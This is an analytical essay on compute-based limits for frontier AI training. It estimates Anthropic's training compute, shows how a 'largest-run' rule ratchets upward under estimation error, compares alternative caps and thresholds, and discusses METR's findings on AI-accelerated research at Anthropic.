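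A model's output speed is weaker evidence. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer if the model is spread over many machines. Nesov calculated that a model writing about 80 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB200 systems could have up to 27 trillion parameters. This is only an upper limit on total parameters, and training compute depends on active parameters, which may be a small share of the total. He guessed that Mythos 5 had 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion were active.

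### Nesov's revision

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models was too high if he is right that Anthropic's disclosure of runs below 10^26 FLOP covers most of those models. In a comment in backslashN's thread, he explains which assumptions he changed, in enough detail for readers to reconstruct the arithmetic.

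1. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or 3×10^26 FLOP. He had also assumed that Anthropic trained in FP8, partly because Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are so much faster in that format. In FP8, 50,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about 87 days.

2. To fit the disclosure, he considered a run with a quarter of the compute, about 7.5×10^25 FLOP. At 120 tokens per parameter, this would make the model half as large, with about 325 billion active parameters.

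3. A model half as large costs about half as much to serve. Anthropic's margin would then be higher than he believed, unless its chips were also running at about half the utilisation he had assumed. He had used 60 to 70 percent and would now need about 30.

4. He chose a compromise of about 40 percent utilisation and 60 tokens per parameter. With less text per parameter, the same compute can train a larger model. The new estimate is 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens, or 7.3×10^25 FLOP.

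5. He also changed the number format to BF16, in which an H100 performs half as many operations per second. The new run would therefore take 25,000 H100s about 84 days at 40 percent utilisation. In FP8, half as many chips would have been enough.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
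| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training compute | 3×10^26 | 7.3×10^25 |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The original assumptions were reasonable before the disclosure. The price and the assumed margin fitted both sets of figures, and only Anthropic's statement gave Nesov a reason to prefer the second. The second set is also a guess, and the real figure could be lower still, because Anthropic gave an upper limit and said that many models had used considerably less.

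The error also affected his forecasts. He had expected the run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use 6×10^27 FLOP in FP8, four times his current estimate, which assumes BF16.

Anthropic had made a similar correction before, telling Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick reported this in a note added to an article on new models, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation in BF16, $30 million buys about 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

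The training compute of Anthropic's largest models remains uncertain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train, based on the company's overall supply of compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, notes that the long-run trend in training compute would predict roughly the same amount. The analysis found no reliable figures.

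Overestimating a rival's compute can lead a lab to break the largest-run rule without knowing it. Suppose one of the Opus 4 models had been the reference run, at 7.3×10^25 FLOP. A competitor that believed the earlier estimate would have thought it could train with up to 3×10^26 FLOP. It could have used four times the compute of the largest run so far while believing that it was complying. An underestimate would only have made it more cautious.

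### Why spending does not reveal the size of a run

Companies' spending is easier to find out than their training compute because investors and journalists follow it closely. Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

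Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic's training runs had grown as fast as its spending, they would have become 64 times larger in three years, going from 2×10^25 FLOP in 2023 to more than 10^27 in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, less than half of it ($4.1 billion) on training models. At the same $2 per H100-hour, $4.1 billion would buy about 3×10^27 FLOP, enough for thirty runs of 10^26. But a training budget usually pays for many models, and for the experiments that Tadepalli treats as a main source of progress in methods, so it can grow very quickly without any single run becoming larger.

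Serving customers takes another large share of a lab's compute. According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, inference made up roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and probably makes up half or more now. If Anthropic also spends half of its compute budget on inference, it had about $5 billion left for everything else in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $140 million, or less than 3 percent of that.

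Epoch AI estimates each lab's total computing capacity from the power its data centres can supply and the kinds of chips in them, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the lab had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

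Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate because Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch's median estimates put OpenAI slightly ahead, but the ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may have had more. Epoch was much more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI.

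These totals show which labs could carry out a very large run, but not whether they did. If OpenAI had used 1.7 million H100-equivalents on one model for 90 days, at 40 percent utilisation in FP8, the run would have taken about 10^28 FLOP. That is a hundred times 10^26, so a lab's total number of chips is weak evidence of whether a particular run exceeded 10^26.

### The second unknown

To compare labs' effective compute, outsiders need to estimate each lab's compute multiplier as well as its training compute. The multiplier is usually harder to estimate because labs keep their best methods secret.

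Customers usually can't tell what share of its parameters a model uses on each token, and that alone can make the multiplier uncertain by a factor of two. Nesov, citing published experiments, estimates that the multiplier is about 3 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token and about 6 for one that uses a thirtieth, both compared with a model that uses all of them.

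Suppose outsiders estimate that Lab E's best model took 10^26 FLOP to train and Lab F's took 2×10^26. They have no reason to think that either lab has better methods, so their best guess is that Lab F has twice as much effective compute. Each lab's training compute and multiplier are both uncertain by a factor of two. This factor is one standard deviation, so each true value has about a two-thirds chance of being between half and twice its estimate. For training compute, this is about as precise as an estimate that Epoch AI rates Confident.

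The calculation is easiest in doublings. Lab F's estimated lead is one doubling. Four quantities are uncertain, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard deviation of the lead is

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 doublings

The estimated lead is therefore only half a standard deviation above zero. If the errors, measured in doublings, are normally distributed, the chance that Lab F has more effective compute is about 69 percent, so naming it as the leader in cases like this would be wrong almost a third of the time.

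The table shows how the result changes if some of the quantities are known. The last column is the ratio between the two labs' estimates needed for 95 percent confidence that Lab F is ahead.

| Who compares the labs, and with what | Uncertain quantities | Chance that Lab F is ahead | Ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, with estimates only | 4 | 69% | 9.8 |
| Outsiders, after both labs publish their compute | 2 | 76% | 5.0 |
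| Lab E, with estimates of Lab F | 2 | 76% | 5.0 |
| Lab E, after Lab F publishes its compute | 1 | 84% | 3.1 |

Lab E does better than outsiders because it knows its own training compute and can use its own method as the reference. But to be 95 percent sure of staying behind Lab F, it would have to keep its effective compute below a fifth of its estimate of Lab F's. Few labs would voluntarily accept such a large margin, and with a smaller one they would run a real risk of passing their rival.

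The errors in the two labs' estimates may not be independent. If outsiders assume the same utilisation for both labs and are wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out in the comparison. If shared errors like this made up half of the variance in each lab's effective compute, the chance that Lab F is ahead would rise from 69 to 76 percent. But many estimates for closed models are less certain than Confident, which would bring the chance closer to 50 percent.

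Errors in the estimates of a single lab's training compute and efficiency can also offset each other. Nesov's revision did not change how well the Opus 4 models performed. If they were trained with a quarter of the compute he had assumed, Anthropic's methods must be about four times as efficient as that assumption implied, and the effective compute stays the same. Inferring the efficiency multiplier from a model's results therefore gives about the same effective compute even when the estimate of training compute is poor.

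But in that case the conclusion rests entirely on the models' results, and it would be simpler to compare the models directly. Ho and colleagues' scale can do this without any assumption about training compute. Direct comparison has its own difficulties, but it is usually a better way to tell which of two released models is ahead. It doesn't help a lab decide how large its next run may be while its competitor's latest model is still unreleased, and the largest-run rule was supposed to settle that question in advance.

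### What disclosure would help

The simplest improvement would be for labs to publish the training compute of each model. This would remove two of the four uncertain quantities in the example for outsiders. It would also be enough to apply the original largest-run rule, which ignores multipliers, provided that the labs counted compute in the same way.

A lab might not have to give an exact figure. If one developer said its largest run used less than 10^26 FLOP and another said its largest run used more, outsiders would know which was larger. Anthropic's disclosure set such an upper limit, but probably not for its largest runs, which are the ones that matter for the rule.

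If a lab publishes the exact total compute used to train a model, competitors can combine it with the model's test scores to work out roughly how efficient the lab's methods are. This would show them that a large improvement was possible, though not how to achieve it, and could influence their own research. The total would also be hard to check without supporting details. If the lab added the number of active parameters and training tokens, anyone could redo the calculation, but customers and competitors could also estimate what the model costs to serve and the lab's profit on it.

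The multiplier would be more useful than the total for comparing effective compute, but also more sensitive. The lab would have to choose a public reference method and report how much compute it used when comparing its own methods with that reference, since many methods help more in larger runs. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data on how their methods' benefits depend on scale, though for a different purpose, to judge whether AI research could speed itself up.

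Comparing labs' losses on a shared test text would not require a reference method, at least for pretraining. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considered loss a much better measure for pacing AI than compute alone, because greater compute efficiency seemed to explain a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Publishing losses helps competitors, but OpenAI has already accepted that drawback.

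Labs could also let someone check their figures in confidence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute providers could verify how much compute a developer uses without revealing proprietary details. Such checks are practical because cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A provider can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know which of them trained the final model or in what number format. Some providers are also competitors, such as Google, which supplies chips to Anthropic and develops its own frontier models.

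Independent evaluators inside the labs could see more than outsiders can. Anthropic already publishes how it allocates its compute, which shows the balance between research and other uses but not the size of any one run. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audited reports of compute use, which could give such evaluators reliable records. If two labs gave the same evaluator access to their training records, the evaluator could compare their largest runs and publish only which was larger.

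## A limit that moves with the largest known run

The fifth premise, that the reference stays fixed, would fail even if every lab published its training compute, because the limit rises whenever a developer completes a larger run. How fast the reference moves still matters, as does whether labs that follow the rule can raise it themselves.

### How the largest known run has grown

Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a decade. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts the growth at four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI now estimates about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The record for the largest known run rises in jumps. The table lists the models that have held it since GPT-4, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

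| Model | Announced | Training compute | Times the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | 1.1 |

The record for training compute grew about 24-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or just under fourfold a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

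GPT-4.5, which came out later in the same month as Grok 3, is missing from the table because Epoch AI put it at 6.4×10^25 FLOP. If that is right, it was a record for OpenAI but not for the field, and OpenAI did not break the rule by training it. But Epoch AI rated the estimate as low-precision and later judged that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which suggests the figure is much too low. Nearly two years later, it is still unclear which lab held the record that month.

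In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Fivefold yearly growth would have taken the record to about 3×10^27 FLOP by then. Labs may have stopped enlarging their runs for a while. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who thought pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Labs may also have done larger runs whose compute outsiders couldn't estimate. Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) points out that no developer has reported the compute of a leading model, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough outside estimate.

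The hardware for a larger run exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A single run using all of that compute would total about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4.

xAI may already have done something of the kind. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said in April that the company's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. The 6-trillion model is twice the size of the one behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. With the same share of active parameters and the same ratio of text to parameters, it would take four times Grok 3's compute, or about 1.8×10^27 FLOP, and the 10-trillion model would take about 5×10^27. One of them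 may become Grok 5, which xAI had planned to release in early 2026 but had still not released in December.

Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates, the quantity a lab would need to apply the rule. Poleg warns that recent values can change as Epoch AI revises its data, so a lab could train right up to the limit and learn a few months later that the limit had been lower.

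### Four meanings of "the largest run so far"

The phrase could refer to the largest run known to the public, the largest run anyone has actually done, the largest run behind a released model, or the largest run by a rival. These can easily be four different runs. The public sometimes knows about a large unreleased model, as with Llama 4 Behemoth, and most recent releases came without a compute figure.

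Suppose the four largest runs in the world are these, and Lab G wants to train a new model with 8×10^26 FLOP.

| Run | Training compute | Model released? | Compute public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab G's own internal model | 1.5×10^27 | No | No |
| Lab H's internal model | 9×10^26 | No | No |
| Lab J's commercial model | 6×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Lab K's commercial model | 4×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Whether Lab G may go ahead depends on the reference.

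| Reference | Whose run sets the limit | Limit | Lab G's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known to the public | Lab K | 4×10^26 | Breaks the rule |
| Largest behind a released model | Lab J | 6×10^26 | Breaks the rule |
| Largest by a rival | Lab H | 9×10^26 | Complies |
| Largest in fact | Lab G | 1.5×10^27 | Complies |

Lab G can't confidently apply the second or third version, because it doesn't know how much compute Lab J and Lab H used. It can be certain it complies with the last version, but only because it has already done a larger training run in secret. If it announced that its new run was smaller than the largest so far, the statement would be true but mislead almost everyone who read it.

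A promise that outsiders can check should therefore refer to the largest publicly known run by a rival. Public knowledge usually lags behind the largest actual run, but this error is safe because it makes the limit stricter.

Anthropic's chart of December 2026 gives an idea of the lag. According to 机器之心, it includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
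|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, the strongest released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| August internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Before the chart appeared, someone comparing only released models would have missed the two best ones. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November with a lower loss than its best public one. So the public reference can lag the frontier by months, whether the rule uses the lowest loss or the largest run.

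The chart is weaker evidence about the size of runs, because it doesn't give FLOP counts. In the thread on backslashN's page, Nesov suspects that even the strongest of the three may have come from better methods rather than a bigger model. If so, Anthropic's lead over its own public models was real, but the largest run may have been no larger than before.

### How the limit changes as labs follow it

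If every lab obeys the rule exactly, no training run exceeds the record, so the record stays at, say, Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP. Capability keeps rising through better methods and heavier use.

The labs behind the leader also keep increasing their training compute until they reach the limit. By Epoch AI's count, only about three notable models a year have historically used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Under a freeze, that group would probably grow, and how its labs rank would depend mostly on their methods.

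No publicly known training run has used more compute than Grok 4's, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth as much. Yet Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 9.5 points higher on the company's internal index than its best in June, Fable 5, which scored 169.9.

Exact obedience requires exact knowledge of the reference, though, and labs don't have it. Suppose that in each round of training the labs read the reference as k times its true size and train right up to what they read. After n rounds the largest run is

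C_n = k^n × C₀

where C₀ is the record at the start. With k = 2, five rounds multiply the limit by 32, although every lab believes it has kept its promise. The table starts from Grok 4.

| Reading error in each round | Growth after five rounds | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 1.9×10^27 |
| 2 times | 32 times | 1.6×10^28 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 1.2×10^29 |

The European Commission's counting standard allows errors of up to a factor of 1.3, but outside estimates are commonly off by a factor of 2. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also listed Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, about twice Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models.

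Overestimates and underestimates of the largest known run don't cancel out, because the record can only go up. A lab that underestimates the record trains a smaller run, which leaves the record where it was, while a lab that overestimates it sets a new record for everyone. If half the labs estimate the record at half its size and the other half at twice its size, the limit still doubles in every round.

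Taking the highest of several estimates adds an upward bias. Suppose five labs have completed runs of the same size, and outsiders' estimate of each run has an independent error with a standard deviation of one doubling. The highest of the five estimates will typically be about 2.2 times the true figure, because the highest estimate tends to belong to the run that outsiders have overestimated most.

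How fast the limit rises depends on how long each round takes. At fivefold growth a year, training compute doubles about every five months. The limit doubles each round, so if labs finish a run, estimate each other's and start again within five months, the rule doesn't slow growth. With one round a year, the limit grows 32-fold in five years, compared with about 3,100-fold on the trend. That would be a considerable slowdown, but the rule was supposed to allow no growth.

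Labs could stop the limit from ratcheting up by publishing the compute of each run when it ends, so that the next round starts from a correct figure. A lab could also leave a margin by training with no more than half its estimate of the reference. But once a lab has overshot the limit, its run becomes the new record, and nothing in the rule lowers the limit again.

A single lab that ignores the rule has a larger effect than honest errors. Suppose it enlarges its runs fivefold a year from 5×10^26 FLOP, while all the others obey exactly but learn about each run six months late. After two years, the lab that ignores the rule is at 1.25×10^28 FLOP, and the obedient labs may train with 5.6×10^27, eleven times the record at the start. The obedient labs always trail by a factor of 2.2 in compute. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency estimated by Ho and colleagues, a lead of about five months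 in methods makes up for that. An obedient lab with slightly better research could therefore have the best model in the world throughout, while its compute limit grows as fast as the runs of the lab that ignores the rule.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a lab uses 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4, but a flaw in the training leaves it with a mediocre model. Even though the model can't do anything new, the run raises everyone's limit tenfold. A more skilful lab would then be allowed to use the same compute, and could train a model far beyond the existing frontier.

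Large runs sometimes produce disappointing models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes reports that recent large runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-4.5 may have set a training compute record that later, better models did not exceed. The rule could count only runs whose model was the best of its time. That would solve this problem, but someone would have to decide which model is best, and avoiding that decision was one of the main reasons for using compute.

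The lab with the largest known run is limited only by its own record. According to Epoch AI's figures, xAI already held the record with Grok 3 when it trained Grok 4. The new run was about 9 percent larger, so xAI would have broken the rule, though nobody could have proved such a small difference from outside. xAI would have complied if it had used the same compute as Grok 3. A leader can repeat a run of the same size as often as it likes, with better methods each time, and advance the frontier with every model.

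Leaving out a lab's own runs when setting its limit makes the limit stricter, but only temporarily. Suppose the leader's largest run took 5×10^26 FLOP and its only rival's took 10^26. The leader's next run can be at most a fifth the size of its last, while the rival's can be five times larger. Once the rival reaches 5×10^26, the leader can return to that level, and both then stay there. The stricter version therefore makes the leader do only one smaller run. That could be quite valuable if the lab used the time for safety work, but few leaders would volunteer for it.

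**A run that starts under one reference and ends under another.** The rule as stated uses the reference on the day a run starts. Whether it uses the start or end date matters more for long runs. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible training run at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer one would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. In nine months, fivefold yearly growth raises the record by a factor of 3.3. If the rule used the reference on the day a run ended, a lab could start a run at three times the allowed size and count on another lab to finish a bigger one first. If nobody did, the lab would have to abandon most of a very expensive run or break its promise, and it would probably break its promise.

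Anthropic's postponed run, which Nesov expects to take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, could become a real example. If Anthropic had adopted the largest-run rule with Grok 4 as the reference, it could not start such a run. But if xAI revealed in March that Grok 5 had taken 1.8×10^27 FLOP, the same run would comply under the version that uses the end date, even though neither Anthropic's model nor the risk from it would have changed.

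The start date is the better choice, with one exception. If a correction during the run shows that the reference was lower than the lab believed, the lab should stop at the corrected figure, since it still can. It should not raise its target if the reference goes up.

A lab can still exceed the original limit through continued pretraining. It can train up to the limit, wait until a competitor sets a new record, and then extend the old run under the new limit. Cumulative counting doesn't prevent this, because the total stays below the reference that applies when the extension starts.

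### A rule meant for followers

The best defence of the moving limit is that it is meant to restrain only the company that adopts it, since one company can't control how large its competitors' runs will be. By adopting the rule, the company commits to not breaking the record for the largest run itself. On this view, it is no objection that the limit rises when somebody else breaks the record, because the company following the rule didn't cause the rise.

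A moving limit is also easier to keep. If a lab froze its runs at the leader's current size while the leader's grew fivefold a year, it would be using 4 percent of the leader's compute after two years. Unless its methods were far better, it would lose customers, staff, and the near-frontier models that Anthropic's 2023 essay described as necessary for safety research. It would then be under great pressure to drop the promise. A follower's rule requires a lab to give up much less, so the lab is more likely to keep it when competition gets worse. If every leading lab adopted the rule and identified the reference run correctly, the largest run would stop growing without anyone having to negotiate a size limit.

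This defence is reasonable, but the promise still lets a follower train a model of any size as long as another lab has trained a larger one. It therefore gives the public no protection if the leading lab is reckless.

The defence also assumes that followers don't influence the leader. A leader whose nearest competitor is six months behind has much more reason to hurry than one whose nearest competitor is three years behind. A follower that keeps its promise not to lead, but stays as close as the rule allows, therefore probably speeds the leader up. It is hard to say by how much, since the leader may have other competitors just as close.

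The most awkward problem is that a lab can be a follower in compute and a leader in capability. Anthropic was probably in that position with some of its 2026 models, although by then it no longer presented itself as a follower. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company, which is listed in the outline of *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document. A follower's rule does not cover a lab that takes the lead while obeying it. A lab that adopts such a rule should say in advance what it will do if its model turns out to be the best, such as delay the release or keep its next run smaller until a competitor catches up.

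## Other ways to write a limit on compute

The largest-run rule fails partly because its limit depends on what other labs do. A limit could instead be a fixed number, follow a schedule, or cover all of a lab's research rather than a single run. The table compares the main versions.

| Limit | What it restricts | What escapes it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Runs above a set size | Better methods and heavier use | An auditor with the lab's training records |
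| Scheduled limit | Runs above a size that rises every year | The same, unless the schedule adjusts for methods | The same auditor |
| Relative limit | Runs above a fraction of the largest | Any run, once someone else's is large enough | Only someone who knows the largest run |
| Falling cap | Runs above a size that shrinks as methods improve | Labs that improve faster than the cap assumes | An auditor for the compute, but nobody reliably for the rate |
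| Research-compute cap | Experiments, training and AI researchers together | Research that the lab disguises or moves elsewhere | An auditor with records of all the lab's chips |

### Fixed thresholds

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, but neither law limits the size of a training run. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. Under SB 53, developers above 10^26 FLOP must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

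The thresholds work as filters for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) proposed this use because more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. Critics objected in 2024 that hard-coding a number relies on scale being a good guide to risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) granted that compute is an imperfect guide, and recommended using it to choose models for closer examination, but not as the only basis for deciding which safety measures they need.

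That reply is good enough for a filter, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses only some time on tests. But a limit has no second stage in which anyone could correct the mistake.

Even a compute threshold used only as a filter can miss the models it was meant to catch. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold, which is a good reason for the 10^25 threshold that the company has favoured since June 2026. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models, 7.3×10^25 FLOP, falls between the two thresholds. The lower threshold would also catch models no better than the original GPT-4, which took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

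A fixed number has a clear advantage over the largest-run rule as a promise, because a lab needs only its own records to comply and nobody else's run can raise the limit. But better methods would keep making the lab's models more capable within the limit.

### Limits that rise on a schedule

One proposal, written after GPT-4's release, would let the largest permitted run grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58 percent. The limit for year Y is

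log₁₀ C_max(Y) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

This gives limits of 6.3×10^24 FLOP for 2026 and 10^26 for 2032. By the proposal's figures, OpenAI would have had to wait until 2029 to release GPT-4. The schedule starts from 2022, rather than the day of the agreement, so that no one can get a looser limit by stalling the negotiations.

The proposal also multiplies a model's compute by any gain in algorithmic efficiency, which makes it a schedule for effective compute. If methods improve sixfold a year and effective compute may grow only 1.58-fold, the number of operations in the largest run has to fall each year to 1.58/6, or about a quarter, of the previous year's number. With threefold improvement, it would have to fall by almost half each year.

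A schedule that counted only operations would be much easier to apply, but effective compute could then grow about 9.5-fold a year. Under either version, a lab that exceeds the limit one year does not raise it for the next, as it would under the largest-run rule.

### A fraction of the largest run

Legislators could also set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, such as a tenth. The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing as compute gets cheaper, while the number above a tenth of the record should be steadier. This helps a regulator that can examine only a few models a year.

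It also means that models can stop being covered by oversight without becoming any safer. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold is 5×10^25 FLOP, and an Opus 4 model of 7.3×10^25 FLOP is above it. If xAI announced that Grok 5 had used 5×10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5×10^26 and the Opus model would be far below it.

A fraction is more useful as a limit for a lab that wants to stay behind, because it leaves room for error in estimating the largest run. If labs overestimate that run by a factor of k and train up to a fraction f of their estimate, their runs can't set a new record as long as k × f is no more than 1. For example, a limit of one tenth works even if labs overestimate the largest run tenfold.

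A limit of one tenth of the leader's compute would also make it hard to lead through better methods. To match the leader's effective compute, the lab would need to be ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that means having methods about fifteen months ahead of the leader's. Staying under this limit is therefore much stronger evidence of restraint than staying just below the record. But the leader can still raise the limit by using more compute, and outsiders need to know how large the leader's run was.

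### A cap that falls as methods improve

A regulator or a lab could try to hold effective compute constant by lowering the permitted training compute every year. If methods improve by a factor of g a year, the limit after t years is

C_max(t) = 10^26 / g^t

The last column of the table shows how many H100 chips a lab would need to complete a run at the two-year limit in 90 days, at 40 percent utilisation in BF16. A run at the original 10^26 would need about 32,000 chips.

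| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 900 |
| 16 times | 6.3×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 | 130 |

At sixfold a year and $2 per chip-hour, a run that just exceeded the limit after two years would cost less than $4 million. A government could probably keep track of everyone with 32,000 of these chips, but it would struggle to track everyone with 900.

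Errors in g also compound. If a regulator assumes that methods improve threefold a year but they improve sixfold, labs can train with four times the intended effective compute after two years and eight times after three. Published estimates of g differ by much more than a factor of two.

A lab with unusually good secret methods would be able to advance the frontier while staying under the cap, even if the regulator had estimated the average rate correctly. An auditor could fix this by dividing 10^26 by each lab's own multiplier, but would then need the measurements that make effective compute so uncertain. A fixed limit on pretraining loss would partly correct for better methods without requiring an estimate of g.

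The falling cap also doesn't slow the research that makes it necessary. Labs could keep building up unused improvements, as they could under a limit on pretraining loss. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a "software overhang".

### What METR found at Anthropic

The case for limiting research compute depends on how much research a lab could do without it. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

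METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

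The unreleased models made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, made without the latest of them, was about 1.7. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The 80 percent is closer to an informed guess, while the doubling is fairly well supported for tasks with clear answers.

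If training compute grows at its usual rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires research to more than double its own pace. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows fourfold and methods improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. A year at twice the pace would bring two such increases, or 576-fold growth. If training compute still grows fourfold, methods have to improve 144-fold, or about 2.8 normal years of progress in one year.

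Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar range of 2.5 to 3. She then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. New methods require both labour and experiments, so if the supply of experiments stayed on its old trend, labour would have to rise by much more than 2.8 times. Under the model Tadepalli uses, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour, it would have to rise more than sixfold. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about tenfold, because she gives labour slightly less weight and allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain from internal models.

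### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli thinks this leaves out an obvious response by Anthropic. If AI lets researchers write and launch many more experiments, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a lab can expand its experiments without enlarging the runs that produce its models.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor. Progress then speeds up by

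K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Increasing both labour and research compute by 2.8 times would be enough, whereas labour alone would have to increase more than sixfold. AI labour would account for 55 percent of the joint effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives about 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research compute, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

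The weak point is the assumption that compute kept up with labour. Additional chips are expensive, and Anthropic also needs them for customers. Its total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but steady growth can't explain a change of pace, so research compute would have to have grown faster than before. A proportional increase also fits badly with the staff's estimate. If AI had made labour twelve times as productive and Anthropic had expanded experiments to match, methods should be improving far faster than METR's results imply, unless good ideas have become much harder to find.

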